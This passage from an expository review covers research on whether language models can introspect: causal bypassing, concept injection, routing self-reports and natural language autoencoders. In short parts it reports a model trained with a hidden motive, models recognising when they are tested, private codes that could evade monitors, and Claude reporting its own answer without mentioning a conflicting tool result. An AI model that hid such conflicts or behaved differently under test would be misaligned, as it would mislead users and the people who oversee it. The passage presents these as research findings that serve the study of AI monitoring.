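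where each x is the option's value on one attribute, rescaled so that the attributes are comparable, and each w is a random weight from −100 to 100. Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, so common sense was no help. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character.

The researchers then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily each attribute counted. Their reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The original models serve as the observer control, and the trained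 models reported the weights clearly better than these outsiders, which couldn't watch them choose. As *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out, anyone who can sample enough choices can estimate the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues got them.

Training the models on correct reports of the weights for half the characters further improved their reports about the other half, which then correlated with the models' choices at 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on existing assumptions about what such people would like. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

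Memorisation does not easily explain the improvement on new characters, because the training contained no weights for them. Perhaps the models learned to bring out knowledge they already had, or learned a form of self-simulation. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to explain its own behaviour. The explanations came to fit the changed model's behaviour better than the original model's, as long as at least about 70% of the training explanations agreed with what the model currently did. At 60% or below, the explanations stopped fitting either model's behaviour.

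Plunkett and colleagues describe the weights as features of the models' internal processes. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because they inferred the weights from choices alone. Choices can fit weights that a system never uses, as with the price-first program for washing machines. The researchers also state that they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. The follow-up by Atkinson and colleagues examined a model's internals for signs that its choices and reports share a cause.

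### Grounded reports and causal bypassing

In a grounded report, some later part of the model reads an internal state, and the report is based on that reading. The obvious test is to change the state and ask the model again. In November 2025, Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett pointed out that a model can pass this test without reading the state, and called this problem causal bypassing.

Two causal diagrams can explain why a model correctly reports an internal state that a researcher has changed. In the first, the researcher's intervention changes the state, and the state causes the report. In the second, the intervention changes the state and also directly causes the report, while the state has no effect on the report. The report is correct in both cases, so a researcher who sees only the report can't tell which diagram is true.

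Betley and colleagues' training could fit either diagram, and so could an experiment with a cue like the professor's opinion in Hase and Potts's training. If the model switches to the professor's answer and reports that the professor influenced it, it may have detected the influence. Or it may have read the sentence about the professor and inferred that such a remark would sway anyone, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects inferred influences from their own theories. To rule out bypassing, the researcher needs an intervention that could plausibly produce the right report only through the state, which is much of the appeal of Lindsey's injected thoughts.

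Morris and Plunkett think this matters for safety because stored self-knowledge may fail in unfamiliar situations. Training can't provide a description for every situation a model might meet. A model that has learned to call itself cautious will still call itself that in a setting where it isn't. A grounded report would instead depend on the model's state in that setting.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, tested this by training small language models to report simple quantities, such as how strongly one neuron, a single unit in the network, responded to a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct examples, the reports were very accurate. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's value during the forward pass, and for many neurons the reports no longer matched it. Reports on neurons in late layers, at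 words some way before the question, were no better than chance. The models had apparently learned to infer the neuron's usual value from the text instead of using its actual value.

In a second version of the training, Tang and colleagues overwrote the neuron with random values and trained the model to report those as well. A model can't guess a random value from the text, so it had to use the neuron. This removed most of the bypassing, and accuracy on normal values stayed the same or rose slightly. The models had trained on English web pages. As Morris and Plunkett's argument predicts, the new method had a small advantage on English Wikipedia and a larger one on Bengali text, where the ordinary reports were less accurate.

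When the researchers in the same study tested the models on texts longer than those in training, the grounded reports followed overwritten values better than the ordinary ones but were less accurate on normal values. Even with grounding, models that had learned to report some neurons or layers couldn't report others. The study also covers only reports of single numbers inside small models, which are very different from a report such as "I weighed price most".

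The table shows which properties a report can have when it arises by each route.

| Route | Behaviourally accurate? | Mechanistically accurate? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | If the model behaves as outsiders would expect | Only if the standard account happens to fit | No, unless the model infers the state from evidence that outsiders could also use |
| Self-simulation | Often for short answers, less often for long ones | Makes no claim about the steps | In the answer, but not in the steps that lead to it |
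| Stored self-knowledge | Until the behaviour changes and the description doesn't | Only if the description covers the steps and still fits them | No |
| Grounded report | Only as far as the state helps to predict outputs | For the state it tracks, though added details may be false | Yes |

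## Changing an internal state and checking whether the report follows

Even if a model's reports matched its recorded internal states perfectly across many different texts, this would not show that the reports are grounded. A trained model's weights don't change while it answers, so the text x that it has received so far determines every activation h in the next forward pass, which means h = g(x) for some function g. Randomness enters only afterwards, when the software picks a token. A model can therefore report h correctly by inferring from x what h is likely to be, without using h.

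Suppose a boiler runs on a fixed timer, and a caretaker reports its pressure correctly every hour. He may be reading the gauge or looking at the clock. More correct reports won't show which he is doing, but changing the pressure at an unscheduled time will. The equivalent test for a model is to keep the text fixed, change the internal state, and see whether the report changes too. Tang and colleagues did this by overwriting the values of neurons, and found that many reports followed the text instead of the changed values.

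### Reports that the input alone could produce

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined two experiments that lacked this safeguard. In the first, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) used sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a baby that you love her or that you hate her. They trained a probe to detect wrongdoing from a model's activations and sorted the sentences into two groups by the probe's score. The model then saw some sentences with their group labels and had to predict the labels of new ones. It did well, but anyone who understands the sentences could do the same.

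Singh and colleagues shuffled the right answers before training the probe, so that the labels still recorded a fact about the model's activations but no longer matched anything in the sentences' meaning. This change made the model's accuracy collapse.

The second experiment, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), gave a model a prompt claiming that the capital of France is Rome, which conflicted with the model's knowledge that it is Paris. The researchers measured how strongly each answer appeared in the activations, divided the measurements into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. For the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained probes on the representations of "France" and "Rome" from before the first layer, with no access to the rest of the prompt. These probes did better than the models, at 50% and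 57%.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey's concept injection, which produced the report of "shouting" described earlier, does keep the text fixed. It works like this:

1. The researcher records the activations at one layer when the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracts the average for the same request about other words. The remainder is a pattern for bread.
2. The researcher tells the model that someone can inject "thoughts" into it and will do so on half of the trials. The model is to say whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
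3. On injection trials, the researcher adds the bread pattern to the activations at that layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. On control trials, nothing changes.
4. The researcher compares the replies. The text is identical until the model writes its first word, so the injection must account for any systematic difference in that word.

Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness. The report must be accurate and grounded. The link between state and report must be internal, which excludes a model that notices from its own writing that it keeps mentioning bread. Finally, the report must come from some representation of the state, not directly from the state itself. A model could fail this last criterion if someone stimulated the neurons that make it say "love" and asked what it was thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and add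 "love" because of the stimulation, without having registered anything about its own state before that word.

The yes-or-no question is meant to deal with this last problem. A bread pattern would push the model towards the word "bread", but it has no obvious connection with "yes, I detect an injected thought", so causal bypassing is a less likely explanation of the "yes" than of the "bread". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

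He tested 50 words on a range of Claude models. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed detection before mentioning the concept, and then named it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. Injection also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

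In one failure, the reply after an injection of "ocean" was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injected state had clearly affected the wording, but the report about that state was wrong.

### Detection without identification

Researchers have since repeated the test on open models, whose activations anyone can record and change. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model gave a false alarm in a few dozen control trials. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%.

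When the models named a wrong concept, they tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever had been injected. "Apple" was the wrong answer Qwen gave 74.8% of the time, and it was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it.

Lederman and Mahowald also found ways to change how often a model identifies the injected concept without much changing how often it detects the injection. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen detected it about as often as before, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, while right ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. They conclude that models detect only that something is unusual, and that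 continued steering then sometimes pushes them towards the right word. If so, a model that reports "an injected thought about apples" may have detected the injection but made up the topic, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects made up explanations.

This account may not fit every model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text. When shown a plain grey image and asked about injected thoughts, Gemma 3 27B gave the injected concept's exact name in 31.3% of trials. With the same injection, but asked for the first word that came to mind, it gave that name in only 3.3%. The injection alone should have produced the word about as often in both cases, so asking about injected thoughts seems to have helped Gemma retrieve the concept. None of the other five models showed this advantage.

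### Is it only a tendency to say yes?

An injection might disturb the model enough to make "yes" a more likely answer to any question. This seems to be what happened in one small model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought, and also asked it questions such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The injection raised the score for "yes" on both kinds of question, and this general rise fully accounted for the apparent detection.

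Larger models show a milder version of the problem. At one layer and injection strength, injected Qwen claimed 29% of the time that the researcher had made it feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than its detection rate for real injections at that layer. But at many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

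Asking where the injection happened avoids the difficulty, because a general push towards "yes" doesn't help a model choose among ten labels. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, gave three small models a text with ten labelled words and added a concept pattern at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label or answer "none". The models picked the right label 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The second figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose yes-or-no answers had been uninformative. These results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also wrongly reported a position in 37% of the trials without an injection.

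Zou and colleagues then found one or two attention heads in each model that help select the position. When they made these heads attend to a word other than the injected one, the most common answer became that word's label. This is good evidence of grounding, because the answer changed with what these heads attended to even though the text stayed the same.

A model may also detect an injection and still answer "no". In trials where models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, but later layers suppressed this signal. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that training models to refuse certain requests contributes to these denials, because it also teaches them to deny having thoughts. Removing the pattern behind refusals from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection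 rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. A low detection rate can therefore partly reflect a learned tendency to deny internal states, rather than a lack of access to them.

### A prompt mistaken for an injection

In Lindsey's design, tampering with the activations and an unusual internal state always occur together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and used a prompt that told the model at length that it was obsessed with, say, sushi and had to relate everything to it. This should also put the model into an unusual state, but through the text.

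The researchers first offered each model two answers, "injection" and "no injection". Gemma 3 27B never gave a false alarm on ordinary control trials. It detected 10.9% of real injections, but reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials where the researchers had only manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B reported an injection about equally often after real injections (35.8%) and prompt manipulations (32.9%).

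It would be unfair to make too much of this, because neither answer really suits a model that has just read a page about its obsession with sushi. Singh and colleagues therefore also offered a third answer, "prompt manipulation". With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
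| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Llama detected an injection, it was almost as likely to attribute it to the prompt as to an injection, although the prompt contained nothing suspicious. With different wording, its accuracy was close to chance and it chose "injection" too often. Qwen3-32B could detect injections when it had two answers to choose from, but with three it mostly answered that nothing had happened. These results fit the view that the models detect only that something is odd.

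In the table, Llama's answer was "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt. This hints at more than a general alarm, but a general alarm could also produce the difference if injections disturb the model more than strange prompts do. The results also varied widely between concepts.

### Why a threshold would be enough

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that even a perfect score on Lindsey's test wouldn't show that a model monitors its own processing, because a simple rule could do as well. The rule would print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of an activation pattern exceeded a threshold.

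To see how this could work, treat the pattern as an arrow with a normal length of 100, and set the threshold at 120. Injecting a concept adds a second arrow of length 75 at right angles to the first. By Pythagoras' theorem, the new length is

√(100² + 75²) = 125,

so the rule prints its sentence. It prints nothing on control trials. Its reports are accurate, they come from inside the system, and they depend on the injected state. But the rule only responds to length. If a strange text produced an arrow of length 130 without any tampering, the rule would still print that someone had altered the activations. If someone swapped the arrow for a different one of length 100, the rule would miss it. Singh and colleagues recommend testing exactly such cases, where size and tampering come apart.

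The size of an injected pattern doesn't seem to be enough to explain why models detect injected concepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that Gemma never reported an injection when they added a random pattern of the same size as the concept patterns. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, random patterns of matching size brought accuracy below chance. Opus 4.1 detected only 9 in 100 random patterns, and only at about four times the strength that worked for concepts.

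Models can detect a large enough disturbance to their activations even when it carries no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) took the activations for one sentence and, at every layer, either zeroed some at random or added random noise. When the disturbance was strong enough, all eight models could tell which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, with at least about 80% accuracy. When asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, most models also answered "yes" more often as the disturbance grew, as we would expect from some kind of threshold.

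*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced how detection works in Gemma 3 27B. By default, a group of "gate" features in the later layers promotes the answer "no". Hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond weakly to a push in some particular direction, and together they switch the gates off. When the researchers reset the 200 most important gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they made the model begin by saying that it had detected a concept, it could still name the concept nearly as often as before. This mechanism is more elaborate than a threshold on size, but it could still be an anomaly detector that triggers the word "yes" without representing the model's state as a state.

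A natural reply is that a functional definition of introspection requires nothing more. Zou and colleagues say that detecting an internally caused change is introspective access, as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. Singh and colleagues accept that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what it does, but object that phrases like "introspective awareness" invite a stronger reading.

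The functional definition seems reasonable for some purposes. A smoke alarm is useful without understanding fire. But its owner needs to know whether burnt toast will also set it off, and no definition can settle that. The gaslight trials therefore matter however we define introspection.

Under either definition, however, a model can successfully detect a state without describing a process. "I detect an injected thought about bread" describes one state at one time. To explain how it added 36 and 59, Claude would have to report several states and how each led to the next. The injection experiments don't require such a report.

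### States that no ordinary text produces

These results may also tell us little about ordinary self-reports, because an injection can put a model into a state that no text would produce. Lindsey acknowledges that injections never occur in training, so whatever detects them must have developed for another purpose. At high injection strengths the model stops making sense, which he calls "brain damage".

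Because planted states are artificial, these tests could overestimate or underestimate a model's ability to report its ordinary states. A model might detect a planted thought only because it clashes with everything around it, and be unable to report the thoughts that normally lead to its answers. Or a model might report its ordinary states quite well but fail on planted ones. For example, if a state is normally held in several places, changing one copy might not change the report, even if the report is grounded in that state.

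Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested Gemma under slightly more normal conditions by giving it an image to look at. With a plain grey image, Gemma detected and identified 41.7% of a set of injected concepts without also reporting that it saw them. With a photograph of an unrelated object, this fell to 1.9%. At double the usual injection strength, Gemma wrongly reported seeing the injected object in the grey image about half the time.

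With a reworded prompt, Gemma reported injected thoughts for 93% of images when nobody had injected anything. For example, it reported "loyalty" for a picture of a dog and "temptation" for one of an apple. The claim of an injection was false, but Gemma may have been reporting real associations that the pictures had triggered, and been wrong only about where they came from.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, he asked Opus 4.1 which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model replied that it was an accident. If he injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the original sentence, it instead said that it had meant to say "bread" and gave a reason. Injecting the pattern after the answer didn't have this effect. So the model judged whether it had intended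 the word partly from its earlier internal state, but it made up the reason for choosing it. People also fill in models' answers in normal use, which makes this ability easier to explain than an ability to notice injections.

Researchers can make the planted states more natural by copying them from a run on another ordinary text, roughly as Lindsey and colleagues did when they swapped Texas for California. The model then enters a state that it sometimes enters, though not normally while reading that text. To test the report "I weighed price most" in this way, researchers would first have to find where in the model the weighing happens, if it happens at all.

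## Comparing reports with what happens inside the network

Researchers can get round this problem by asking a model about something they already know how to find. Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain dozens or hundreds of small sub-networks, called experts, and for each token a router scores the experts and activates the few that score highest. Anyone who runs the model can record the router's choices, but nobody can tell from its answers alone which expert handled a word, because renumbering the experts would leave its ordinary answers unchanged.

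### Which expert handled the word?

In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Jonas Geiping trained several models to answer questions such as which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Proprioception lets people know where their limbs are without looking. Geiping says a model has something similar only if the state it reports exists whether or not the model reports it, and nobody can read that state off the text. The report must also be grounded, meaning that a natural change in the state changes the report even when the text stays the same.

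The main experiments used LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small model with 32 experts in each of 22 layers. Training had two stages:

1. The model read an ordinary prompt, a question about one of its tokens, and a ready-made answer sentence in which it had to supply the expert's number. The training software recorded the router's choice during that same forward pass and used it as the correct answer.
2. The model answered an ordinary request, then received a question about the routing of an earlier token and replied in its own words. The software again recorded the actual routing and trained the model towards the right number.

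The software had to record the choice again each time because training changes the weights, and the routing changes with them. A stored answer would soon describe an earlier version of the model, and the current model could match it only by inferring the likely answer from the text. Geiping also kept a running table of the expert that most often came first for each token at each layer. When the table gave the right answer, the example counted only a tenth as much, so the model gained little by memorising the table.

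Random guessing would be right 3.1% of the time, and the lookup table was right 19.0% of the time. A model trained only on this question scored 71.7% after the first stage and 70.5% in free conversation after the second. On the questions the table got wrong, the model scored 70.2% and 62.5%.

Other questions were harder. The table below gives the accuracy in free conversation of models each trained on a group of related questions.

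| Question about a token | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which expert came first? | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Which expert came third (or another given place)? | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| What share of the weight did the first expert get? | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| What was the strongest prediction that didn't come next? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| From which layer on did the top prediction stay the same? | 40.2% | 42.1% |

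The last question is the closest to being about how a prediction developed, and the model did only slightly better on it than the table. But the model answered correctly in 34.0% of the cases where the table was wrong, so it must have used something besides the table.

A model could beat the lookup table without reading its own routing, because the table predicts routing from one token at a time, while the model could make better guesses by using the rest of the text.

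### When rounding changes the routing

The same text normally produces the same routing, but rounding can change it. Computers round the numbers in a forward pass, and the exact result can depend on how many other texts the machine is processing at the same time. The differences are tiny, but they can change which expert ranks first when two have almost equal scores.

Geiping collected cases in which the routing differed between runs on single texts and runs on batches. The trained model still accurately named one of the two candidates, but it was effectively guessing which had come first. Its report did not follow the router's choice, and probably depended on something earlier, such as the activations from which the router calculates its scores, or an estimate of those scores based on the text.

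This is a harsh test, though, because LFM2.5 activates four experts for each token. Two experts that nearly tie for first will normally both run, with almost equal weight, so swapping their order barely changes what later layers receive.

Geiping also made larger changes by forcing the router to choose differently. Models that had completed both stages of training reported the imposed routing significantly more often than chance, except when Geiping replaced the top expert with a random one, even though their training had included no such changes. The altered routing may also have disturbed the parts of the model that produce the report.

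A random expert is the replacement that is hardest to predict from the text and the router's scores. The failure is therefore consistent with the near-tie result, and suggests that the reports depend heavily on which expert would normally have come first. The above-chance results suggest some grounding as well, though they would be weaker evidence if the router had already scored the imposed experts highly. Tang and colleagues reduced a similar problem by overwriting neurons with random values during training. Geiping's training did not include imposed routing, so it is not yet known whether the same remedy works for experts.

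### From a state to a process

A model that answered all of these questions correctly would still not have described the process. "Layer 17 ranked expert 9 highest for 'cat'" doesn't explain why expert 9 ranked highest, what it calculated, or whether the model's answer depended on it. A complete list of experts for every token and layer would only record where the computation took place.

A model might also correctly report a state that it never uses, like the circuit that did not use its record of whether the first pair of objects matched. An account of the process would have to include which states depend on which.

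Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about how their outputs depend on their internal activations. For example, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, is completing "Paris is the capital of", a researcher can replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The result depends on which layers and which word the researcher chooses.

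Li and colleagues ran many such swaps and trained a copy of Qwen to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. They also trained a copy to predict what would happen to Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question if they removed a hint such as "Hint: A". For comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the result.

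| Model making the predictions | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The two tasks test different kinds of self-knowledge. Removing a hint changes the input, so the trained copy could predict the result from a good model of its own behaviour, by working out how it would answer without the hint. Swapping activations changes the inside of the model, and even a complete list of Qwen's answers to ordinary inputs would not be enough to predict the result. Qwen's advantage over Llama was 25 percentage points on the hints but only 10 on the swaps, so much of its lead may come from knowing its own behaviour.

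Llama's 54.1% also suggests that a model can predict the effects of many swaps from general regularities, such as which layers usually matter for recalling a fact. Each prediction covers only one link between an internal state and the answer. A model that predicted many links correctly would be much closer to describing its process than one that named experts, but it would still have to combine them.

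Li and colleagues take the results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals. In a further task, they asked models what kinds of input activate a given feature of Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored the descriptions out of 100 for similarity to existing labels. Llama's trained copy scored 76.2 and Qwen 70.3, but two close relatives of Llama scored 77.0 and 77.1. The advantage in this task seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, rather than from being the same model.

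The trained copies describe the original model and not, strictly, themselves, because the researchers kept the original fixed as the target and changed only the copies' weights. The researchers also caution that in high-stakes settings, people must always check such descriptions against more rigorous methods.

### Descriptions that can rebuild an activation

Li and colleagues had to run experiments or collect labels to get the right answers for training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by scoring a description according to how well another model could rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder works as follows:

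1. The researchers take an activation h from one layer of a model while it processes a text.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it in a few short passages.
3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, reads the description without seeing h and produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

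The quality of the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. For three Claude models, the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Anthropic's plain-language announcement *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text. A separate copy of Claude writes each description about an activation it is given, so these aren't ordinary self-reports. But they raise the same question of whether the text matches what happens inside the network, because they sound like a model explaining what it is thinking.

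These descriptions can be informative. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and used that answer instead of the tool's. Tracing the model's features, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for 36 + 59, supported this account. In another test, an automated investigator looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% with other tools.

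The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the states described affect what Claude writes. When Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit-related words in the description with mouse-related ones. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations. This made Claude rhyme on "mouse" or "house" instead about half the time. The original description had therefore identified a state that affected the rhyme, although this test did not cover the rest of the description.

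### A description can be false and still score well

A description that allows a perfect reconstruction can still be false. Suppose a researcher opens the clock machine that adds 8 and 6, gets 14 and subtracts 12. At the moment when it holds 14, a verbalizer might write either of these:

- "The sum is 14, and the machine will now subtract 12."
- "The sum is 14, and the machine will now look up 14 in a table."

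Both descriptions contain the number 14, which is all a reconstructor needs to rebuild the state perfectly. Both would therefore get the highest score, even though the statement about the table is false.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify a language model's internal state without explaining what the state does. In their example, a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor, which rebuilds the state from the description, to identify it. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction further from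 the original. Researchers could test which claim was right by changing the state and watching the output.

It is partly true that false claims usually make the reconstruction worse. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims did more damage on average than removing false ones. But the trend was noisy, and false claims related to the topic mattered more than unrelated ones. We would expect this if words close to the right subject help the reconstructor, whether or not the claim is true.

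Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it correctly. The reconstructor of a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B scored which of two descriptions better fitted an activation. It scored the activation's own description above one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it scored that description above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance (standard error 6.7 percentage points).

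The rivals shared at least 96% of their wording with the originals, which explains why the reconstructor treated them almost alike. Denamganaï also had to assume that the originals were true, which is generous because these descriptions contain many false statements. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model compare the claims in descriptions with the texts that produced the activations. For four released autoencoders, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims.

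Using the same descriptions, another model correctly answered 79 to 86% of questions about properties of the text, such as its topic or tense. One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how both results are possible. The text gives the real name of someone who uses a stage name. The description conveys that a real name is coming but suggests several invented names, including "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

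*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar pattern by replacing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. The reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This figure is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The descriptions still supported good reconstructions overall, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses their gist.

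Further training may not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common. They could limit this increase by rewarding descriptions for helping to recover a noisy copy of the activation, but this reward doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

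Training can also produce a private code, in which the verbalizer makes false statements that the reconstructor has learned to decode. Dingeto found such codes in small artificial systems, where a separately trained reconstructor relied much less on the false statements but still relied on the true ones. The released autoencoders do not seem to have developed such a code so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could paraphrase descriptions or translate them into French with little loss, and Denamganaï got a similar result with paraphrases.

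### Claims about what the model is thinking

All these measurements are of false claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and reconstruction gives no direct evidence for them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied one such claim, that Claude believes it is being tested. According to Anthropic, the descriptions suggested this on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. The descriptions therefore track some difference between tests and ordinary use. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, the rate might have changed in the same way if the underlying state represented only how artificial a prompt looks, which would not amount to a belief about being tested.

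The verbalizer's initial training is another reason for caution. Before training it on reconstruction, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read many texts and describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the corresponding activations. The verbalizer therefore first learned to reproduce another model's guesses about how language models think, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 probably came from people's explanations of arithmetic.

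Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer may infer things that aren't in the activation, and that the method currently gives no insight into the algorithms a model implements. Each description covers one activation at one layer, and recording only part of a system can leave the rest of the process undetermined. They recommend treating the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means, as they did with 491.

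### Do choices and reports use the same parts?

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a sign of grounding that they could measure without reading the model's reports. If a model's choices and its reports about them use the same parts of the network, that is evidence that the reports depend on what produces the choices.

One study used a test devised by Plunkett and colleagues. The model, here Qwen3-32B, learns to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters, each with five hidden weights. For each character, the study inferred the weights behind the model's choices from 16 new decisions and averaged 24 of its reports of those weights.

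The model had learned to choose fairly well before it could report its preferences. The researchers therefore compared an early and a late checkpoint (copies of the model saved during training). The early checkpoint's reports matched its choices poorly, with a correlation of 0.25, while the late checkpoint's matched them well, with a correlation of 0.83. The model was never trained on reports, so the improvement came from further training on choices.

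The researchers suspected that the preferences had moved to where the model's existing machinery for talking about things could use them. They had trained the model through adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each layer, so they could remove the adapters from some layers and see what was lost. In the late checkpoint of the 64-layer model, these removals affected both choices and reports five or six layers earlier than in the early checkpoint.

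The researchers tested this more directly in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its reports were inaccurate when they trained all 40 layers, but much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers never improved the reports in this way. The location of the preferences therefore seems to matter, although the researchers can't explain why the preferences moved in the larger model.

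### Measuring the overlap

To compare accurate and inaccurate reporters, Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. For each pair, they chose a new character and used the same examples to train two small adapters, one on the early checkpoint and one on the late checkpoint. They kept a pair only if both models chose well (a correlation of at least 0.9) and the reports matched the choices closely in the late model (above 0.9) but poorly in the early one (below 0.3).

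They then gradually switched each new adapter on and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the change in the model's output. They did this once for choices and once for reports, which gave two long lists of scores, a and b. The attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Suppose an adapter had only three parts, with scores of 3, 4 and 0 for choices and 0, 4 and 3 for reports. The two tasks share only the middle part, and their similarity is 16 / (5 × 5) = 0.64. If the scores for reports were also 3, 4 and 0, the similarity would be 1. If the tasks used different parts, the similarity would be 0.

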